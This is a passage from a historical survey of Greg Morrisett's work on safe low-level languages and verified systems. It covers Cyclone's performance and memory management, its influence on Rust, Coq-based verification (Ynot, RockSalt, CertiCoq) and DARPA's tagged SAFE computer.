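| grobner (algebra with polynomials) | 3,260 | 14% | 2.85 |
| mini_httpd (web server) | 3,005 | 9% | 1.02 |
| http_load (web utility) | 2,072 | 6% | 1.00 |
| ncompress (file compression) | 1,964 | 7% | 1.36 |
| tile (computation on arrays) | 1,345 | 11% | 1.68 |

The web programs ran about as fast as in C, probably because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Programs that compute constantly were up to three times slower, and a few small tests of pointer arithmetic were six times slower. Bounds checks explain only part of the slowdown, since grobner still took 2.49 times as long as in C without them. Copying fat pointers, which are larger than ordinary pointers, also took substantial time, and garbage collection accounted for about half the slowdown in cfrac.

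Cyclone also exposed array errors in three of the original programs. In mini_httpd, the code that protects the password file compared the end of the requested file name with `.htpasswd`, and if the name was too short, it read memory before the start of the name. The error in grobner, which dates from the mid-1980s, made its multiplication routine produce unpredictable answers for four of the ten test cases that came with the program.

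These are good results, but Cyclone's designers chose and converted the programs themselves, and none had more than about 4,000 lines. An outsider with a large system would presumably have found conversion harder. A rival system, CCured, needed almost no changes to C code. It did this by choosing the layout of pointers itself and relying on a garbage collector, which took away some of the control that Cyclone was meant to preserve.

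Converting real C code also led the designers to change some of their ideas. They considered it a flaw that one case of a C `switch` statement continues into the next by default, so they removed this behavior from Cyclone. Programmers then had to inspect every `switch` they converted for places where C's behavior was intentional, and the designers eventually restored C's rule.

### Freeing memory by hand

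Regions suit data that a program can discard at the end of a block, but they work less well in a server, which runs in an endless loop. A region created outside the loop keeps growing because it is never freed, and one created inside can't keep data from one pass to the next. Cyclone later added two more kinds of pointer, and Swamy, Hicks and colleagues described and tested them in *Safe Manual Memory Management in Cyclone*.

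A *unique pointer*, marked `\U`, is the only usable pointer to its data. Suppose p is unique:

```
int *\U q = p;    // p is now unusable
free(q);          // q is now unusable
*q = 7;           // rejected
```

Because no other usable pointer to the data exists, the program can free it safely. Programs often need a second pointer briefly, for example to pass to a library function, so Cyclone lets them *borrow* one. The borrowed pointer gets a fresh region name that exists only for the current block, and the program can't use the original until the block ends. The rule that caught `new_counter` also stops the borrowed pointer from escaping the block.

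Unique pointers can't represent data that several parts of a program share, so Cyclone added *reference-counted pointers*, which keep a count of the pointers to a piece of data and free it when the count reaches zero. The programmer has to update the count explicitly. With either kind of pointer, a programmer can still forget to free something, although a garbage collector or an enclosing region can eventually recover the memory.

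The new pointers worked well for servers. Boa, a web server, ran about 2% slower than in C and needed much less memory than the Cyclone version that relied on garbage collection. MediaNet, a program that forwards network data, handled up to 60% more traffic when it could free each packet immediately.

Linux device drivers were much harder. Swamy and colleagues had to change 36% to 57% of the lines in three drivers, and then another 10% to 26% to manage memory by hand. Linux fixes the layout of many records and leaves room for only an ordinary pointer, so they could rarely use fat pointers and instead had to write code that let the compiler prove each array access safe. This is probably the most important negative result for Cyclone, because drivers are the kind of program for which C programmers need low-level control.

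Morrisett's grant report gave an average slowdown of about 60% for Cyclone on small test programs, compared with about 650% for Java. By then the compiler could often prove a run-time check unnecessary. When it compiled its own source code, which is written in Cyclone, it removed over 92% of the NULL and bounds checks.

### The end of Cyclone

Cyclone's designers wanted to attract outside users as well as learn about low-level safety, but they largely failed to attract users. The grant report lists researchers at AT&T and six universities who used Cyclone, mostly for prototypes. Jonathan Goodwin, a language designer, wrote in his essay *The Fascinating Influence of Cyclone* that "almost no one has used it". He had shown a draft of the essay to Morrisett and other members of the team.

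The team stopped work around 2006, when the grant ended. According to Cyclone's website, the research was finished and the developers moved on, and the code won't build on modern 64-bit computers without some effort. The driver results suggest that companies with large C systems would also have faced a lot of conversion work to adopt a language that only a research group maintained.

Some of Cyclone's ideas reached C programmers in other ways. Fortify, the security company Morrisett advised, adapted parts of Cyclone's analysis for a product that looks for flaws in source code. Morrisett also drew on Cyclone when he worked on Microsoft's tools for finding security flaws. David Tarditi, who had built the TIL compiler with him, later worked with Michael Hicks of the Cyclone team on Checked C, a Microsoft project with similar aims.

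### Influence on Rust

Graydon Hoare, then at Mozilla, began the programming language Rust as a private project in 2006. The *Influences* page of Rust's reference manual lists Cyclone and the ML Kit, an earlier system for ML, as sources of Rust's region-based memory management. The bibliography in Rust's guide for compiler developers includes the 2002 Cyclone paper on regions and the later one on unique pointers.

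The resemblance is easy to see. In Rust, the type of `larger` is

`fn larger<'a>(a: &'a i32, b: &'a i32) -> &'a i32`

where `i32` is a kind of whole number and `'a`, which Rust calls a lifetime, does the job of ρ. *Rust with Pointer Lifetimes*, Niko Matsakis's proposal to add regions to Rust, also gave each pointer argument a fresh region and inferred the regions of local variables, as Cyclone does. It included unique pointers that a program could borrow or swap. The proposal doesn't mention Cyclone, however, and Rust's designers drew on other research too. Cyclone itself built on earlier work, particularly Mads Tofte and Jean-Pierre Talpin's regions for ML. Morrisett told Goodwin that what Cyclone added was a single framework that could hold many different techniques.

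Unlike Cyclone, Rust gave up compatibility with C's syntax, so existing C programs have no easy path to it. Rust also made single ownership, an option in Cyclone, the normal way to manage memory. It allows either one reference that can change a piece of data or any number that can only read it. This rule prevents two threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, from changing the same data without coordination. Cyclone's designers had planned to use locks for this. Rust also lets programmers mark code as `unsafe` when the compiler can't verify it. Many important libraries depend on such code, and a mistake in it can break the safety guarantee.

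Rust also had the money and staff that Cyclone lacked. Mozilla began sponsoring it about three years after Hoare started, and the first stable version came out on May 15, 2015. The Rust Foundation's *Technology Report 2025* (2025) described Rust's growing role in the world's infrastructure, although the foundation exists to support Rust and is hardly neutral. In August 2026 the project announced its first "Maintainers in Residence", contributors funded to work on Rust. In September the Rust Blog (2026) announced a place for Scott Schafer, who works on the build tool Cargo. The old C code that motivated Cyclone remains a problem, because programmers must either rewrite it in Rust or connect the two languages. The foundation runs an initiative on interoperability.

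## Machine-checked software and the SAFE computer

At Harvard, Morrisett turned to formal verification, which can show that a program gives the right answers, something type checkers like those for typed assembly language and Cyclone can't do. Proofs about real software can run to thousands of lines, and people make mistakes in proofs that long, so he and his colleagues used Coq to check theirs.

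### Proofs in Coq

Coq is a functional programming language as well as a proof assistant, and its types can contain logical statements. Chlipala, Malecha and colleagues (2009), in *Effective Interactive Proofs for Higher-Order Imperative Programs*, gave division as an example:

`div : nat -> forall n : nat, n <> 0 -> nat`

Here `nat` is the type of whole numbers from zero up. The function takes a number to divide, a divisor n, and a proof that n is not zero. A program that calls `div` without such a proof fails the type check. A function that averages a list therefore has to test whether the list is empty, and the branch for non-empty lists supplies the proof. Other types can specify everything a program must do. For example, a sorting function's type can require it to return the items it received in the right order.

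Users still have to find the proofs, either by entering commands that break a statement into simpler ones or by writing small programs that search for a proof automatically. Coq then produces a complete proof, and a small program at its core checks it. A bug in the search may waste time, but it can't make Coq accept a false theorem.

This keeps the trusted computing base small. It contains the proof checker, the specification and any assumptions the user adds without proof. People usually run a Coq program by having Coq translate it into OCaml, a relative of ML, so they also have to trust that translation and the OCaml compiler.

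### Ynot and a verified database

Functions in Coq must finish and can't change memory, because a function that ran forever could pass for a proof of anything. System software changes memory all the time. Nanevski, Morrisett and colleagues (2008), in *Ynot*, extended Coq to cover such programs. In Ynot, the type of a program e includes a precondition P and a postcondition Q, written {P} e {Q}. If memory satisfies P when e starts, and e finishes, then the memory and the result satisfy Q. Two of the basic rules are, for any v,

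```
{ p ↦ v }  free(p)  { emp }
{ p ↦ v }  p := w   { p ↦ w }
```

where `p ↦ v` describes a single slot of memory at address p that contains v, and `emp` describes no memory at all. After `free(p)` the program no longer satisfies the precondition for writing through p, so Coq rejects the write. Cyclone's unique pointers prevent the same error, but Ynot's conditions can also specify exactly what a queue or a hash table should contain.

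In the first version of Ynot, removing an item from a queue took 7 lines of code and about 70 lines of proof. Chlipala and colleagues rebuilt Ynot to handle most routine proof steps automatically, which made proofs roughly ten times shorter. Their version relied on one axiom that nobody had yet shown to be consistent with Coq's logic. If the axiom was inconsistent, users could prove anything, including false statements.

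In *Toward a Verified Relational Database Management System* (2010), Malecha, Morrisett and colleagues used Ynot to build a small database that keeps its tables in memory and answers queries in a subset of SQL, the standard query language. They proved that it answers each query according to the query's mathematical meaning, and that saving and reloading a table leaves it unchanged, provided the disk works. The database lacked the protections needed when several users make changes at once or a crash interrupts an update.

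The hardest proofs concerned B+ trees, the structures databases use to find records quickly. A linked list connects the leaves of a B+ tree, so more than one pointer leads to each leaf, but Ynot's logic works best when the parts of a structure don't overlap. These trees are a sensible target for proof, since Malecha and colleagues counted around two dozen bugs related to them per version in the change log of BerkeleyDB, a widely used database. Seemingly minor decisions, such as how to represent the columns of a table, also took a lot of time because their effect on the proofs was hard to predict. When Auerbach, Hirzel and colleagues (2017) chose Coq for a query compiler, they cited the Ynot database as part of the evidence that Coq was mature enough.

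### Software fault isolation

Typed assembly language and proof-carrying code both need a compiler that supplies types or proofs, while software fault isolation (SFI) works on code from any language, including C. A tool inserts instructions that force every write and jump to stay within the program's own memory. Before the program runs, a checker confirms that these instructions are present.

Suppose a program may write only to addresses from 20000000 to 20ffffff, in hexadecimal. Before each write, the tool inserts an instruction that clears every bit of the address that isn't set in 20ffffff. The result lies either in the permitted block or in a block at the bottom of memory that the system leaves unused. This leaves valid addresses unchanged and makes invalid ones harmless, and it is faster than testing each address and stopping the program if the address is invalid.

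An attacker could try to jump directly to the write and skip the inserted instruction. Robert Wahbe and colleagues, who introduced SFI in 1993, prevented this by reserving a register that always held a safe address. Their method depended on processors whose instructions all have the same length. On Intel's x86 processors, instructions range from 1 to 15 bytes and can start anywhere. The bytes

`b8 cd 80 00 00`

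put a number in a register. If a program jumps to the second byte, however, the processor reads `cd 80`, which on 32-bit Linux is a request to the operating system. A checker that reads the program from the beginning would never see this instruction.

In *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture* (2006), McCamant and Morrisett solved the problem by dividing the code into 16-byte chunks. Their tool adds padding so that no instruction crosses a chunk boundary. Before a jump to a computed address, it clears the last four bits of the address, so the program can land only at the start of a chunk. It also keeps each protective instruction in the same chunk as the write or jump it protects, so no jump can land between them.

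The method slowed a standard set of 12 programs by 21% on average, mostly because of the padding, and made them 1.6 to 2 times larger. McCamant and Morrisett also wrote a machine-checked proof that a simplified checker is sound. Although McCamant had never used a proof assistant before, the proof took less than two months. The proof covered only a handful of instructions, and other researchers later found bugs in the real checker's decoder, the part that determines which instructions a sequence of bytes represents.

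### RockSalt

Google adopted aligned chunks, with 32 bytes instead of 16, for Native Client, a part of the Chrome browser that ran machine code from websites. Its safety depended on a checker that Google's programmers had written by hand in C. Participants in a Google contest found exploitable bugs in early versions. In *RockSalt* (2012), Morrisett, Tan and colleagues built a replacement checker and proved it correct in Coq. Two of the five authors, Edward Gan and Joseph Tassarotti, were undergraduates, according to Harvard SEAS (2012).

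**The processor model.** A proof about machine code needs a precise description of what each instruction does, and none existed for the part of the x86 that Native Client used. The team wrote one in three stages:

1. A decoder turns bytes into instructions. The team copied its patterns from the tables in Intel's manual.
2. A translator breaks each instruction into simple steps. An addition, for example, becomes steps that fetch two values, add them, store the sum and set the flags that record facts such as overflow.
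3. An interpreter carries out the steps on a model of the registers and memory.

The decoder covered over 130 instructions, and the translator over 70. Where Intel's manual left an effect unclear, the model allowed any result, and the proof had to hold for all of them. The team also proved that no sequence of bytes decodes to two different instructions. Their first attempt failed because they had miscopied one bit in a rare form of `mov`, the instruction that copies data.

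This proof couldn't show that the model matched Intel's hardware, so the team tested the model against a real processor. They had Coq translate the model into a simulator, ran the same programs on both, and compared the registers after each instruction. They tested over 10 million instructions from randomly generated C programs in about 60 hours. These tests missed the error in `mov`, and compilers never use some forms of instruction, so the team also generated random instructions directly from the decoder's patterns.

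The RockSalt checker reads a program from its first byte and compares it with three patterns: an ordinary permitted instruction, a jump to a fixed address, and an instruction that aligns an address, followed immediately by a jump to that address. It rejects the program if nothing matches. At the end, it confirms that every fixed jump leads to the start of an instruction it has matched and that an instruction starts at every 32nd byte. Coq generated the tables for recognizing the patterns, and the team proved that the tables agree with the decoder.

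**What the team proved.** On 32-bit x86 processors, Native Client relied on segment registers, which tell the hardware which areas of memory a program may use. The proof had to show that an accepted program can never change these registers or its own code, and never leaves its code area. Call a state of the machine *appropriate* if all this still holds. It is *locally safe* if, in addition, the processor is about to run something the checker matched, from its beginning. An appropriate state is *k-safe*, for k greater than 0, if every possible next state is either locally safe or (k−1)-safe. The main theorem is:

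**If a state is locally safe, it is k-safe for some k.**

The machine is therefore never more than k steps from a locally safe state. For ordinary instructions and fixed jumps, k is 1. For an aligned jump, k is 2, because the machine is only halfway through the pattern after the first instruction. As in the soundness proof for typed assembly language, each step preserves a property that makes the next step safe. But this argument needs no types and applies to the actual bytes of a program.

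RockSalt's checker was about 80 lines of Coq, or fewer than 100 of C. Google's had about 600 statements, though some supported floating-point instructions, which RockSalt didn't handle. On a generated program of about 200,000 lines of C, RockSalt took 0.24 seconds and Google's checker 0.90 seconds. On small programs there was no measurable difference. An earlier verified checker for ARM processors needed about 2.5 hours for a program of 300 instructions, because it constructed a new proof for each program. RockSalt's proofs were done once for all programs, but they took about 10,000 lines of Coq, in addition to about 5,000 for the model and checker.

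The team translated the checker from Coq into C by hand so that it would fit into Native Client without OCaml. They proved nothing about the C version, but it agreed with Google's checker on all of the more than 2,000 small generated programs they tested. Users also had to trust the C compiler, the processor model and the parts of Native Client outside the checker. The model covered only one processor running one thread, with no interrupts. Despite these limits, a few dozen lines of C are much easier to inspect than Google's original checker. Google announced in 2017 that it would move from Native Client to WebAssembly, a different format for running fast code in browsers.

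### CertiCoq

Morrisett later worked on CertiCoq with Andrew Appel's group at Princeton and researchers in France. CertiCoq is a compiler that addresses the gap between a program proved correct in Coq and the machine code that runs. It translates Coq's own language into a subset of C, which CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, can turn into machine code. The developers wrote CertiCoq in Coq so that they could prove that each stage preserves the program's meaning. It is now open-source research software that works on real Coq programs. The developers have proved most of the stages correct but not the whole chain, so CertiCoq reduces the trusted computing base but does not yet remove the compiler from it.

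### The SAFE computer

RockSalt added protection to an existing processor, while SAFE, a DARPA project that ran from 2010 to 2015, tried to design a secure computer from scratch. Benjamin Pierce, who led the work on languages and proofs at the University of Pennsylvania, blamed the insecurity of existing computers partly on the need to stay compatible with complicated processors, huge operating systems and unsafe languages in his slides *CRASH/SAFE* (2011). The defense company BAE Systems ran the project. Hrițcu, in *CRASH/SAFE*, counted 40 people on the team, four of them at Harvard.

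**Tags.** An ordinary computer doesn't record whether a word of memory contains a number, an address or an instruction. The project's final report, *Semantically Aware Foundation Environment (SAFE) for Clean-Slate Design* (Reubenstein, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2016), described 128-bit words, with 64 bits for the data, 5 for its basic type and 59 for a tag. The tag was the address of further information, such as who may read the data. While one part of the processor carried out an instruction, another checked the types and looked up a rule for the tags. The rule determined whether the instruction could go ahead and what tag its result would get. If the rule wasn't in a fast store on the chip, software worked it out. Pointers included the bounds of their block of memory, like Cyclone's fat pointers, but in SAFE the hardware enforced the bounds.

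SAFE used tags partly to keep secrets from leaking. Adding a secret number to a public one gives a secret result. A program can also leak a secret without copying it, for example by returning 1 if a password contains a certain letter and 0 if it doesn't. SAFE therefore also tracked whether secret data had influenced which instructions a program was running.

Breeze was the project's language for applications. In one example, Bob wants a company's program to prepare his taxes, but he doesn't trust the company with his finances, and the company won't show him the code. He labels his data and lets the program read it without giving it the right to remove the label. The program can calculate his taxes, but everything it derives from his data stays private until he releases it.

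Errors were particularly difficult to handle. If a program stops only when a secret number is zero, anyone who sees it stop learns the secret. An attacker could also crash a program by sending it data that it wasn't allowed to inspect. In 2013, Morrisett, Pierce and three others worked out a solution in which an error becomes a special value that the program can label and pass around like any other, instead of being interrupted. They proved the mechanism correct.

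In a conventional operating system, one program, the kernel, can do anything, so a single bug in it can expose the whole machine. SAFE divided the kernel's work among separate services, such as the scheduler and the memory manager, and gave each only the authority it needed. Programs didn't share memory and communicated over streams. The garbage collector and the code that interpreted the security rules still had great power.

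Reubenstein and colleagues tested the protections with a deliberately badly written program for launching rockets. An attacker could use one flaw to mark a target as approved in the database. The launch still failed, because the final step checked the tag for the commander's signature, which the attacker couldn't forge. An attempt to write past the end of a buffer only crashed the attacker's own request.

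Morrisett's group at Harvard helped design Breeze and also worked on Tempest, a lower-level language. *Tempest* (Tov, 2013) presents the language as joint work with Morrisett and others. It drew on Cyclone and Rust, but could leave some checks to the hardware. The project team had planned to use Breeze throughout, but some of its features were hard to support directly on the SAFE processor. Tempest was adequate for the operating system and the demonstrations, so the team never finished the compiler from Breeze to SAFE.

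The SAFE team proved theorems about simplified models and tested larger parts of the system with random inputs. They had hoped to verify the operating system's actual code, as other researchers had done for seL4, a small kernel, but Pierce told Muehlhauser in *Benjamin Pierce on clean-slate security architectures* (2014) that the code was too big and changed too fast for a small group. The most important theorem covered how the rules stored on the chip interact with the software that supplied them. It showed that, on a simplified version of the hardware, a program's secret inputs can't affect its public outputs.

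The real machine couldn't give such a strong guarantee, because useful programs have to release some information. Even a message that a program had processed 100 records, 42 of them secret, would break the rule. SAFE therefore let programs with the right authority remove labels, and people had to inspect the places in the code where this happened. Reubenstein and colleagues conceded that programming under these rules was tedious and that existing software wouldn't easily run on SAFE. The project delivered a working prototype on reprogrammable chips but no commercial computer.

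### What verification adds to security

On November 5, 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, published *Greg Morrisett on Secure and Reliable Systems*. In the interview, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, asked Morrisett about SAFE and computer security in general. In the 2014 interview with Pierce, Muehlhauser raised the common objection that many security failures come from dangers nobody thought of when writing the specification, and that proving a system meets its specification does not prevent those failures.

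Pierce had already given some scores, which he called a gut guess. He gave 1 to an unverified but well-engineered and well-tested system, and 8 to one with a fully verified operating system. A finished version of SAFE, with proofs about its core mechanisms and random tests of some larger parts, would get about 4. He didn't give a 10 even for full verification, because every proof rests on assumptions, for example that nobody is heating the processor with a hair dryer to make it malfunction.

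Pierce accepted that proofs don't protect against dangers the specification omits. But he argued that writing a specification forces someone to think carefully about what the system should guarantee, and that the proof then exposes mistakes in the specification, which needs debugging as much as the program does. He had seen this with Unison, a program for keeping copies of files in sync that he wrote with Jérôme Vouillon and Trevor Jim, one of Cyclone's designers. They specified that each file must end up either fully updated or untouched. Because a connection can fail at any moment, this had to hold throughout the run, so they wrote the code differently. Pierce thought it would have been nearly impossible to find all the affected places later.

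This is a good argument for writing specifications, but it does less to justify the work of a full proof. Pierce himself said that random testing against a specification gives much of the benefit for relatively little effort. RockSalt provides evidence for both sides. The attempt to prove that its decoder was unambiguous exposed an error that the team's early tests had missed. But its processor model doesn't include how long instructions take, so the theorem couldn't rule out attacks like Spectre, disclosed in 2018, which uses timing to work out the contents of memory that a program isn't allowed to read.
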